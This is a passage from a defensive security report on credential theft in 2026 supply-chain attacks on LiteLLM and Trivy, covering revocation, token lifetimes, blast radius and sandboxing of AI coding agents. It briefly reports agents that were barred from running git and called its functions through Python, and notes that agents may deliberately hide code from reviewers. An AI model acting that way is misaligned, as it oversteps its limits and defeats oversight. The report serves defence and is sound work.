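| One-hour token | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
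| 90-day key | 45 days | 24 hours | 45 days |
| Key without expiry | Unlimited | 24 hours | 60 days |

How quickly the owner acts makes no difference to the one-hour token, but it matters a great deal for the other two. Removing the malware does not shorten the exposure. After the October attack on LiteLLM, an Aikido researcher quoted by Help Net Security warned that anyone who had installed the malicious version should treat their credentials as compromised, even after updating.

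Defenders seldom know when a credential was stolen, so they should measure its exposure from the earliest time the theft was possible. For LiteLLM's master key, that was its publication on 27 May, 136 days before the attacker used it. With a 90-day lifetime, the key would have expired by 25 August, 46 days before the intrusion. That might have prevented the attack, though an attacker who already had the key could have acted sooner.

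Okta, which sells identity management software, argues that the harm from the March attack on LiteLLM depended largely on whether victims revoked their stolen tokens before the attackers used them. Williams (2026) cites Wiz's finding that the March attackers tested stolen secrets as little as 24 hours after taking them. In October, the first tests came within about four and a half hours. A company that needed a full day to revoke its keys could have been too late both times.

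### How a thief survives a rotation

Suppose an attacker has copied a service account token that can read a project's secret store. The team knows about the break-in but not which token the attacker holds. It replaces a publishing key on Monday and a cloud key on Tuesday, each time putting the new key in the store and cancelling the old one. On Wednesday it cancels the service account's token. By then the attacker has read both new keys, and so still has access even though the team has cancelled every old credential.

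Trivy's maintainers think something like this may have happened to them in March. Their advisory, as the vulnerability database GCVE reproduces it, calls the rotation "not atomic". In databases, an atomic change happens completely or not at all. No team can rotate credentials that way across GitHub, Docker Hub and several cloud accounts, because no single system controls them all. But a team can get much the same protection by cancelling every old credential that opens the store before putting anything new there, or by keeping the new secrets in a separate store that no old credential opens.

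A provider can replace a single credential in one step. Cloudflare's *Rotate Stream broadcast keys for live inputs* (2026) describes a function for live video that, in one request, revokes the old broadcast keys, disconnects anyone still using them and returns new ones. Cloudflare also records the date of the last rotation, so an owner can find keys that have never been changed. Other services let the old and new credentials overlap. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, lets a user have two access keys at once so that programs can move to the new one gradually. The overlap prevents outages during ordinary maintenance, but during an attack it gives the thief more time to use the old key.

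People often say "rotate" when they mean "revoke". In its analysis of the October attack, quoted by The Vanguard USA, LiteLLM blames "failing to rotate a potentially exposed key", though revoking it was the step that mattered.

### A safe order of response

| Step | What the defender does | Why it comes at this point |
|---|---|---|
| Isolate | Cuts the affected machines off from the network | The malware can no longer send out secrets or fetch new code |
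| List | Writes down every credential the machines could read or request | Nobody will revoke a key that is missing from the list |
| Revoke | Cancels those credentials, working from a clean machine | Each hour of delay adds to the exposure time |
| Rebuild | Sets the machines up again from a clean base | Any malware left behind could steal the replacements |
| Reissue | Creates new credentials, with narrower permissions where possible | There is now a safe place to keep them |
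| Verify | Tries each old credential and confirms that the service rejects it | Mistakes in the earlier steps come to light |

Revoking stolen credentials before a rebuild and issuing new ones after it keeps the new keys safe without leaving the stolen ones working in the meantime. Published advice often combines the two steps. LiteLLM's clean-up instructions for October, as IT-Administrator reports them, leave both until after the rebuild. Anyone who follows them literally leaves the stolen keys working until the rebuild is finished, which could easily take longer than the attacker's four and a half hours.

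The list of credentials to revoke has to include any the attacker may have created. An attacker with an administrator's key can usually create new accounts and keys, which keep working after the original key is revoked. The intruder at Salesloft, for instance, added a guest user to the company's GitHub account.

Some credentials, such as the private key to a cryptocurrency wallet, have no issuer who can cancel them. The key works for as long as the wallet exists, so if it is stolen, the owner has to move the money to a new wallet before the thief takes it. Aqua Security includes cryptocurrency wallets in its clean-up list for Trivy's users.

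Replacing a key can also make users doubt the new one. LiteLLM changed its image-signing key two days after the October attack, in a commit that GitHub at first showed as unverified. An intruder had just been using the project's accounts, so a careful user might have suspected that the attacker had changed the key. In an update on 30 October, LiteLLM said that GitHub now showed the commit as verified, and it published the new key's fingerprint, a short code for checking that a key is genuine.

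The main drawback of revoking credentials before reissuing them is the outage in between. Builds cannot publish, agents cannot reach their models, and a gateway stops serving every team that shares it. The secrets in LiteLLM's scanning job included some for production databases, so revoking them all at once could have stopped far more than the build. A company can limit the damage by first revoking credentials that can read or create others, then those that can publish software. It might leave a key that only reads public data active until the replacement is ready. If it does not know which permissions a key has, it has to choose between an outage and the risk of leaving the attacker a way in.

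### Testing whether the old key still works

LiteLLM listed its leaked master key for revocation, but nobody revoked it. A simple automatic test would have caught this by sending the platform a harmless request with the old key every hour and raising an alarm whenever the platform accepted it. The same test would have exposed Cline's mistake with its npm token, which did not appear on the management page that the team checked.

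A program can test whether an old key has been revoked by making a request with it. The service should reply that it does not recognize the key. A reply that the key lacks permission usually means the key is still valid. The program should also make the same request with the new key, because a network fault could otherwise look like a successful revocation. Some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking with the issuer, so the test may have to run for hours before the old token fails.

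Trivy's case is harder because its maintainers did rotate credentials. If they overlooked one, they would probably have left it out of the test too. It would have been more reliable for each service to cancel every credential it had issued before a cut-off date, whether or not anyone had listed it. After the attackers returned in March, Aqua Security did something similar by locking down all the automated actions, service accounts and tokens in its open-source organization.

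If the attackers read the new secrets during the rotation, testing that the old keys no longer worked would have missed it, because every old key would still have failed. The team could have found the risk by comparing when each new secret was stored with when the old credentials lost access to the store. The attackers may have read any replacement that was in the store before that access ended, so the team should replace it again.

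Robert, who writes a technical blog, argues that a botched rotation is worse than none, because Trivy's gave the public 18 days of false assurance. Users might indeed have been more careful with new Trivy releases had they known the rotation was incomplete, but without any rotation the attackers would have kept all of their original access. His better advice is to make every rotation complete, verify it, and audit how the old secrets had been used. Such an audit might have shown the attackers reading the store. He also notes that Aqua has not said how many credentials it missed or why, so it is impossible to tell which check would have worked.

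The company that issues a key can also revoke it without waiting for the customer. Prior's *Automatic API key invalidation coming in 2026* announces that Octopus Deploy, which makes software deployment tools, will start doing this in 2026. Since 2022, GitHub had been telling Octopus when it found Octopus keys in public repositories, but Octopus only emailed the owners. Prior admits that revoking the keys automatically will disrupt customers whose systems still use them.

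This would have been a good remedy for a forgotten revocation, but it probably would not have covered LiteLLM's master key, because it works only for keys with a recognizable format and an issuer that can cancel them. Operators of LiteLLM's gateway make up their own master key, according to the setup instructions in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes*. If the Agent Platform works the same way, no outside company could have cancelled the key.

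### The limits of short lifetimes

Short-lived tokens expire even if nobody remembers to revoke them, but malware can use a token within seconds of stealing it. An expiry time of an hour does not stop such attacks. According to Aqua Security, if the Trivy stealer could not reach the attackers' server and found a suitable GitHub token, it used that token to create a public repository in the victim's account and uploaded the stolen data there. The TanStack attackers took an identity token from a running release job and published packages with it.

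Malware can also request new tokens from the machine's own identity, as the code in Microsoft's agent-framework tried to do. The relevant exposure then depends on how long the malware stays. If L is the lifetime of each token, and nobody withdraws the machine's right to request them, the attacker's access lasts for up to

E_total = (t_removal − t_infection) + L

If malware runs for three days on a build machine with one-hour tokens, the attacker can have access for up to 73 hours, which is the three days plus the lifetime of the last stolen token. In Help Net Security's report on agent-framework, Eric Paulsen of Coder recommends deleting the build environment after each job and making its credentials expire within an hour. For a ten-minute job, this limits the attacker's access to at most 70 minutes. Developers' laptops are a bigger problem because developers don't wipe them after each task.

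Refresh tokens create a similar gap, since a thief can use one to keep renewing access for as long as the token works. The Codex refresh tokens that codexui-android stole reportedly do not expire.

Some services limit this by replacing the refresh token every time an application uses it. If the thief uses it first, the real application later presents a token the service has already replaced. The service can treat this as a sign of theft and cancel the whole series of tokens, which forces the user to log in again. But if the user has stopped using the application, nobody presents the old token, and the thief can keep renewing access unnoticed.

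### Tokens that work for only one client

A different approach is to make a stolen token fail on any other machine. A client-bound token works only together with a private key, which the client never sends. One standard for this is DPoP, short for Demonstrating Proof of Possession:

1. The client creates a pair of keys, one private and one public.
2. When it asks for an access token, it sends a short statement, called a proof, that includes the public key and that it has signed with the private key.
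3. The server that issues the token records a hash of the public key in it.
4. For each later request, the client signs a new proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token.
5. The service checks that the proof is recent, fits the request and comes from the key recorded in the token.

A thief who copies only the token cannot sign the next proof, so the service rejects the request.

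Mutual TLS does the same job when the client opens the connection. In ordinary TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, only the server presents a certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key. In mutual TLS, the client does so too. The issuing server records a hash of the client's certificate in the token, and the service accepts the token only over a connection made with that certificate. This is awkward if a proxy between the client and the service ends the client's connection and opens its own, because the service then receives the proxy's certificate. DPoP proofs can pass through a proxy because they travel with each request.

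Okta recommends DPoP to stop attackers from using stolen tokens on their own client or from their own internet address. But DPoP does not check the address, so a thief who also copies the victim's private key can sign valid proofs and use the token from anywhere. The Trivy stealer searched for files containing TLS private keys, so it might well have taken the DPoP key along with the token.

A security chip can hold the key so that software cannot copy it. Malware on the machine may still be able to use the chip to sign proofs, or send its requests through the agent's own process. It can also prepare proofs with later times for use elsewhere, unless the service requires each proof to include a fresh random value supplied by the service. Client binding therefore does little against malware that is still running, but it is much more useful against the stealers in these incidents, which copied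 whatever they found and sent it away for later use. With the key in a chip, removing the malware would end nearly all of the thief's access.

Many of the keys stolen in these attacks were ordinary API keys and access tokens that had no such binding. Okta suggests restricting static tokens to approved internet addresses, which is cruder but does not need a private key.

### Rotation on a schedule

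Security guides commonly advise companies to replace keys at regular intervals, even when nothing suggests theft. Auth0, which is owned by Okta and sells login services, recommends this in *Defending Against AI-Powered CLI Supply Chain Attacks* (2025), along with an expiry date on every token. It describes a hypothetical attack much like the one on Nx and argues that a token lasting only a few days would have given the attacker much less time to use it. But the malware in that example immediately uses the stolen GitHub token to publish the victim's secrets, so a limit of a few days would not have stopped it.

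Whether a schedule helps depends on how long the thief waits. Suppose a key lasts for a period R before its owner replaces and revokes it, and the theft happens at a random moment in that period. If the thief first uses the key after a delay d, the chance that it has already stopped working is

P = min(1, d / R)

| Delay before use | Key lasts one hour | Key lasts one day | Key lasts 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
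| 4.5 hours (AWS keys stolen in October) | 100% | 19% | 0.2% |
| Nearly 5 days (LiteLLM's release keys, if stolen on 19 March) | 100% | 100% | 5% |
| 136 days (LiteLLM's master key, counted from the leak) | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replacing keys every 90 days would have done little to hinder the attackers who acted within hours or days. It would have disabled the forgotten master key, but only if someone had revoked the old key each time.

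Replacing API keys on a schedule takes work and can break a service, and on an infected machine it gives the thief the new key. A team busy with routine rotations may also have less time for urgent ones. Opponents of scheduled changes can cite the US standards agency NIST, which tells services in its 2025 digital identity guidelines not to make people change passwords periodically, and to require a change when there is evidence of compromise. People who have to keep changing passwords tend to choose weak or predictable ones. API keys don't have this problem because a computer generates them at random.

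Credential replacement should be automatic. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate issuers agree on rules for website certificates, voted to reduce the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Supporters argued partly that revocation is unreliable. Most organizations will need to automate renewal, because 47 days is too short to manage by hand. A company that replaces its keys automatically also knows which programs use each one, so an emergency revocation should cause fewer surprises. This is a reason to give agents and build jobs tokens that expire within hours wherever a service supports them. Replacing the remaining keys every 90 days is a reasonable fallback, but stolen keys must still be revoked.

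Nobody seems to have published a measurement of whether shorter lifetimes reduced harm. Researchers could estimate the benefit by leaving marked keys where thieves will find them and recording how long the thieves take to use each one. With enough of these delays, the formula would give the share of thefts that each lifetime could stop. The three delays in the table are too few for that, and all come from attacks on LiteLLM or its users.

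## Limiting what a compromised agent can reach

Owners can revoke a stolen key only once they know about the theft, and a thief may use the key within hours. How much the thief can do before the owner revokes it depends on what the key gives access to. Companies determine this when they give an agent its credentials and decide where the agent runs.

### Blast radius as a graph

A blast radius can be drawn as a graph. Each component or resource is a node, such as an agent, a build pipeline, a repository or a published package. An arrow, or edge, runs from one node to another if code in the first can use a credential to read or control the second. A token that opens 50 repositories therefore adds 50 arrows. The blast radius of a component u is every node v that an attacker can reach from it by following arrows:

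B(u) = {v : a path leads from u to v}

Suppose a company has 50 repositories, each with its own build pipeline, and ten of the pipelines can each publish a package. Counting every repository, pipeline and package as a node gives 110 nodes. A coding agent files pull requests to one of the ten repositories whose pipelines can publish.

If the agent holds an organization owner's token, an attacker who takes over the agent can write to all 50 repositories, change their workflows, run code in all 50 pipelines and publish all ten packages.

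Now suppose the token covers only one repository and cannot change workflow files, which GitHub controls with a separate permission. The agent's pull requests still trigger the tests, so the attacker's code also runs in that repository's pipeline. The attacker's further access then depends on the secrets available to the test job.

| Agent's token | Secrets in the test job | Repositories | Pipelines | Packages | Blast radius |
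|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | Any | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |
| One repository, no workflow changes | None | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| One repository, no workflow changes | The package's publishing token | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| One repository, no workflow changes | An owner's token | 50 | 50 | 10 | 110 |

Narrowing the agent's token reduces the number of nodes a compromised agent can reach from 110 to 2, but a single broad token in the test job undoes that improvement. A company therefore has to check every credential along the path, not only the agent's own.

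The count gives a documentation repository the same weight as a package with millions of users, although an attacker can also use the package to reach every machine that installs it. The count can also miss arrows. An attacker with an owner's rights can create new ones by adding keys or changing rules, and a build job that can request new cloud tokens has an arrow to the cloud account even if it stores no key.

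### A counterfactual for October 2026

LiteLLM's agent platform needed a GitHub token only to file pull requests, but it held an owner's token. The middle column below follows *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026). The right-hand column is a counterfactual that assumes the platform's token covered one repository and could not change workflows, with everything else unchanged.

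| Attacker's step | What happened | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the agent platform | The leaked master key worked | The same |
| Take the platform's GitHub token | It gave an owner's rights over every repository | It opens one repository |
| Steal two engineers' tokens | New workflows on throwaway branches sent them out | Possible only if an existing job exposes them |
| Alter the release pipeline | The attacker failed to get approval, then used the owner's token to remove the restriction | The restriction stays in place |
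| Publish version 1.107.0 | One engineer's token started the release and another approved it | Unlikely without another way to insert the malware |

The theft of the engineers' tokens is the least certain step. The attacker's workflows took whatever secrets the build system gave them. These included tokens for several other internal systems, where the attacker looked for more keys, mainly for AI model providers. If LiteLLM's ordinary test jobs could read the same secrets, the attacker could have altered a test instead of a workflow and still obtained the engineers' tokens.

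The attacker could have used those two tokens to start and approve a release under the rule that LiteLLM had just relaxed. But the release would have contained LiteLLM's own code unless the attacker also found a way to change the code or the pipeline. The attacker had tried to do this quietly by proposing a change to the release repository. The attempt failed because, according to Jensen and Wang, approvals there were tightly restricted. A narrower token would therefore probably have prevented this release, though perhaps not the theft of other secrets.

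### Service identities instead of personal accounts

A service identity belongs to a program rather than a person. On GitHub, for example, a company can register its agent as an app, choose the repositories and actions it may use, and give it tokens that expire after an hour. A personal token often carries every right its owner has accumulated. In March, the attackers used one maintainer's account to expose 70 private repositories within minutes, according to Boost Security.

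Personal tokens can also bypass checks meant for people. GitHub normally makes owners confirm their identity again before sensitive changes, but Jensen and Wang point out that tokens from its command-line tool are exempt. Malware can also use personal tokens to send out data. Aqua Security notes that the Trivy stealer needed one for its backup method, which was to upload data to the victim's own GitHub account. The token that GitHub gives each build job by default would not have worked.

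A service account is no safer than a person's account with the same rights. For example, a service account called aqua-bot published the malicious Trivy release. Service accounts can also outlive the project they were made for, because nobody feels responsible for them. Okta recommends naming a human owner for every agent, which at least gives someone the job of removing access the agent no longer needs.

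Standards for agent identity are still developing. The Model Context Protocol's June 2025 authorization rules require a tool server to reject tokens issued for other services and forbid it from passing a client's token to another service. A token stolen from one tool server should therefore not work on another. However, authorization is optional under the protocol, and the rules cover only servers that an agent reaches over HTTP. A tool server on the agent's machine is supposed to take its credentials from its environment, where the credential-stealing malware in these incidents looked for them.

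In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, asked for comments on a proposed project to apply existing identity standards, such as OAuth, to AI agents. The proposal imposed no requirements.

Some products already separate credentials by user. LiteLLM's *v1.83.7-stable* release notes announce separate OAuth tokens for each person who uses a tool server through the gateway, so each request can carry that person's access instead of a shared account's.

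### Separate environments for tests, scans and releases

In March, the scanner in LiteLLM's pipeline could read the release passwords because all steps shared one environment. Running the scanner in a separate environment removes that access. This kind of separation contains a compromised step, but it does little against someone who can rewrite all the steps. LiteLLM made the change before October, but it did not stop the second attack because the owner's token controlled the workflows that define the environments.

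LiteLLM's other clean-up work had a similar limit. Dholakia and Jaff report that the company deleted roughly 6,000 open branches after the March attack so that attackers could not misuse them, but in October the attacker created new ones.

Aqua Security's commercial product, which the company builds separately from its open-source projects, is the best example of separation containing an attack. On 1 April, with its investigation almost complete, the company still had no indication that the attack had affected the product.

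This is Aqua's own statement, although an outside incident-response firm, Sygnia, worked on the investigation. The statement also doesn't show which separation mattered, because Aqua's delay in adopting new Trivy versions would by itself have kept the malicious release out. LiteLLM also says the October attack did not affect its private enterprise release, but doesn't explain in its incident notice what protected it.

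Strict separation can slow an emergency response. In October the malicious Docker images stayed online 57 minutes longer than the PyPI package, and Jensen and Wang write that the company had to wake the people who had access to its Docker registry. Giving more people full access would have sped up the removal but given attackers more accounts to steal. Where a registry allows it, a company could let on-call staff withdraw a release without letting them publish one.

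### Containers and virtual machines

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer, 2026) describes Terok, an open-source system that combines several of these controls. Terok runs each coding task in its own container, where the agent can install packages and run commands without asking for permission. It treats the model, any instructions injected into the model and the code the model writes as untrusted.

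Programs in a container have their own view of files and processes, but they still use the host machine's kernel, the core of its operating system. A flaw in the kernel can let malicious code escape the container. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which makes escape harder. Terok uses containers by default and offers small virtual machines as an experimental option. Vyskočil and colleagues exclude escapes from their threat model, so their claim that malware inside a container cannot affect the host assumes the isolation works.

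Even an ordinary container keeps the other credentials on a developer's laptop out of the agent's reach, unless the developer gives the container access to the whole home directory. But a container restricts only the programs that run inside it. Running the agent alone in a container would not have contained the malicious LiteLLM package on Callum McMahon's laptop, because Cursor started the tool server directly on his Mac.

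### A proxy that uses the key

An agent has to authenticate to its model provider, so even a container that holds only the agent would normally include at least one valuable key. Terok keeps that key in a vault outside the container. The agent sends its request without the real key, and a proxy adds the key before forwarding the request to the provider. Malware can copy every file and environment variable in the container without finding a key that works elsewhere.

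According to LiteLLM's *May Townhall Updates*, its gateway can store the OAuth tokens for tool servers, add them to requests and refresh them, without ever returning them to the client.

Malware in the container can still send requests through the proxy for as long as it runs. It might read a user's email through a mail tool or run up a large bill with a model provider. The proxy should therefore accept only the kinds of request the agent needs and cap the agent's spending. Removing the malware ends the attacker's access, whereas an attacker who had copied a key could keep using it after the malware was gone.

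The proxy must also send each key only to the service it belongs to. ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* reports that researchers at the security company Check Point found a flaw that let any user of a vulnerable LiteLLM gateway direct its requests to a server of their choice and capture the provider keys. LiteLLM fixed the flaw in version 1.83.9.

### Outbound allowlists

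An outbound allowlist blocks every network connection except those to approved addresses. Terok's firewall uses one. In Help Net Security's report on agent-framework, Eric Paulsen of Coder recommends one for build systems.

Few build jobs need to contact the lookalike domains that received data from the Trivy stealer and the October LiteLLM stealer, or webhook.site, which received the agent-framework data and the LiteLLM engineers' tokens. A strict allowlist would have blocked the first destination tried in all four cases.

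Attackers can get around an allowlist by using a permitted service. The malware in Nx uploaded stolen data to GitHub, and the Trivy stealer could do so as a backup. A build job that needs GitHub cannot block the whole site, and an allowlist of domain names does not distinguish the company's account from anyone else's. Terok reduces this problem by giving each task a local copy of the repository. The agent pushes its work there, and a person decides what to forward to GitHub, so the agent can submit code without connecting to GitHub.

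The list of allowed addresses also depends on the people who maintain it. When a program in Terok tries to reach a new address, the user can get a desktop notification and choose whether to allow it. A busy developer could easily approve an address with two transposed letters, like the one used in the Trivy attack. If the developer refuses too many addresses, the agent may be unable to fetch a package or read documentation it needs.

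### Approval by a second person or device

The simplest form of approval is to have a person confirm every command before the agent runs it. Vyskočil and colleagues consider this effective while the person pays attention, but expect most developers to eventually give up and allow everything. They also reject lists of forbidden commands. They mention reports of agents that were not allowed to run the version-control program git and called its functions from a Python script instead.

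Terok lets the agent make many small changes in its local copy of the repository, then has the user review the result before forwarding it. The user makes fewer decisions this way, but each is harder, and Vyskočil and colleagues admit that a reviewer may struggle to find code that an agent has deliberately hidden. They cite a study by Mohammed Latif Siddiq and others of more than 33,000 pull requests from agents, and conclude from it that thorough review takes more human effort, especially for security. Reviewing the result also doesn't stop a stealer that runs when the agent installs a package.

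Release approval is a separate control that protects users if someone steals one engineer's account. At LiteLLM, the owner's token could override it, and Jensen and Wang acknowledge that the token could also override the office-device rule. They believe the attacker used the other engineers' tokens only to attract less attention in the audit logs.

An attacker who takes over an account that can change an approval rule can weaken or remove the rule. A company can reduce this risk by reserving owner rights for an account that nobody uses for daily work and whose token no agent or build job holds. LiteLLM hurriedly did something similar when it suspected that the attacker had taken over GitHub accounts. It removed every member from its GitHub organization except one account it trusted, which it temporarily made an owner.

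### One gateway or many keys

An LLM gateway is a credential proxy for a whole company. It makes revocation easier, and it records which agent made each request, which helps investigators find misuse. But an attacker who breaches the gateway can steal every provider key at once.

A small example shows when the exchange is worthwhile. Suppose 20 agents each use five providers, with a separate key for each connection, or 100 provider keys in total. Let p be the yearly chance that malware steals the keys on any one agent's machine, and q the chance that it steals those in the gateway. The expected number of provider keys lost in a year is

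without a gateway: 20 × 5 × p = 100p

with a gateway: 100 × q = 100q

The gateway reduces the expected loss only if it is harder to compromise than a typical agent's machine. Suppose each agent's machine has a 5% chance of being compromised in a year and the gateway has a 2% chance. The company would then lose an average of five keys a year without the gateway and two with it. Losses would be rarer with the gateway, but each would involve all 100 keys.

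There are reasons to doubt that q is low. According to ITPro, Check Point found a second flaw that let users with read-only access take over a LiteLLM gateway. Obsidian Security's *Breaking LiteLLM* describes another chain of flaws and explains what an attacker who controls the gateway can reach. The attacker can read provider keys in plain text in the configuration and decrypt those in the database. If the gateway also serves tool servers and agents, the attacker gets their OAuth tokens and service accounts too. Keeping those tokens on the gateway, out of the agents' reach, protects them from credential-stealing malware on an agent's machine but makes the gateway a more valuable target.

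Central logs can themselves leak credentials. The logging bug that LiteLLM disclosed in March could expose API keys to administrators who viewed spending records and to anyone with access to the company's monitoring data.

A gateway failure can also take every agent offline. In September 2026, gateways at one of LiteLLM's enterprise customers ran out of memory and crashed in two waves over three days, causing thousands of requests to fail. LiteLLM traced the fault partly to a change that passed records of failed requests through a function for masking credentials.

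A company with many agents probably still benefits from a gateway, because otherwise its keys would be spread across machines that install new packages every week. It should run the gateway on a separate machine with pinned software and set spending limits at the providers. If it split 100 keys evenly among four gateways, a thief who broke into one would get only 25, though a malicious release of the gateway software could still reach all four if they updated together. A company with two or three agents may do better to give each agent a few narrowly limited keys.

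### Agents that need broad access

The main objection to these limits is that they make agents less useful. Vyskočil and colleagues themselves argue that coding agents should work for long periods without supervision. An agent that can run its own tests, look up missing information and install packages can correct its mistakes before returning to the user. If it has to stop for permission at each step, it loses most of its advantage over a chatbot.

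An agent can have great freedom inside a container without holding powerful credentials, an approach that Terok puts into practice. The agent can run a thousand commands on one project without access to any others. An agent that works on 50 repositories over a year usually needs only one at a time, so a company can issue a new token for each task and delete the container afterwards.

Some tasks need wide access at once. In the earlier example, an agent that updates a vulnerable library across the company has to write to all 50 repositories. If the agent can push branches but not change workflows, and the test jobs hold no secrets, its blast radius is 100 nodes (50 repositories and 50 pipelines). That is not far below the owner's 110, but it excludes the ten packages through which an attacker could reach other companies.

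The reply is weakest for a general assistant that reads email, manages a calendar and buys things. Access to private data makes the assistant useful, and an attacker who controls a mailbox can often reset the passwords to other services. Vyskočil and colleagues do not think a sufficiently safe environment for such agents is feasible yet. An owner can still separate some of the access, for example by letting the assistant read mail and draft replies but not send them, though it then can't complete tasks that require sending.

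Experiments are needed to measure how many tasks agents fail to complete because of such limits. Vyskočil and colleagues describe Terok's design but don't report how many attacks it blocks or how many tasks agents fail to complete in it. A fair test would give the same agents the same tasks with broad and with narrow access, plant marked fake keys and malicious packages in both setups, and count the leaked keys and unfinished tasks.
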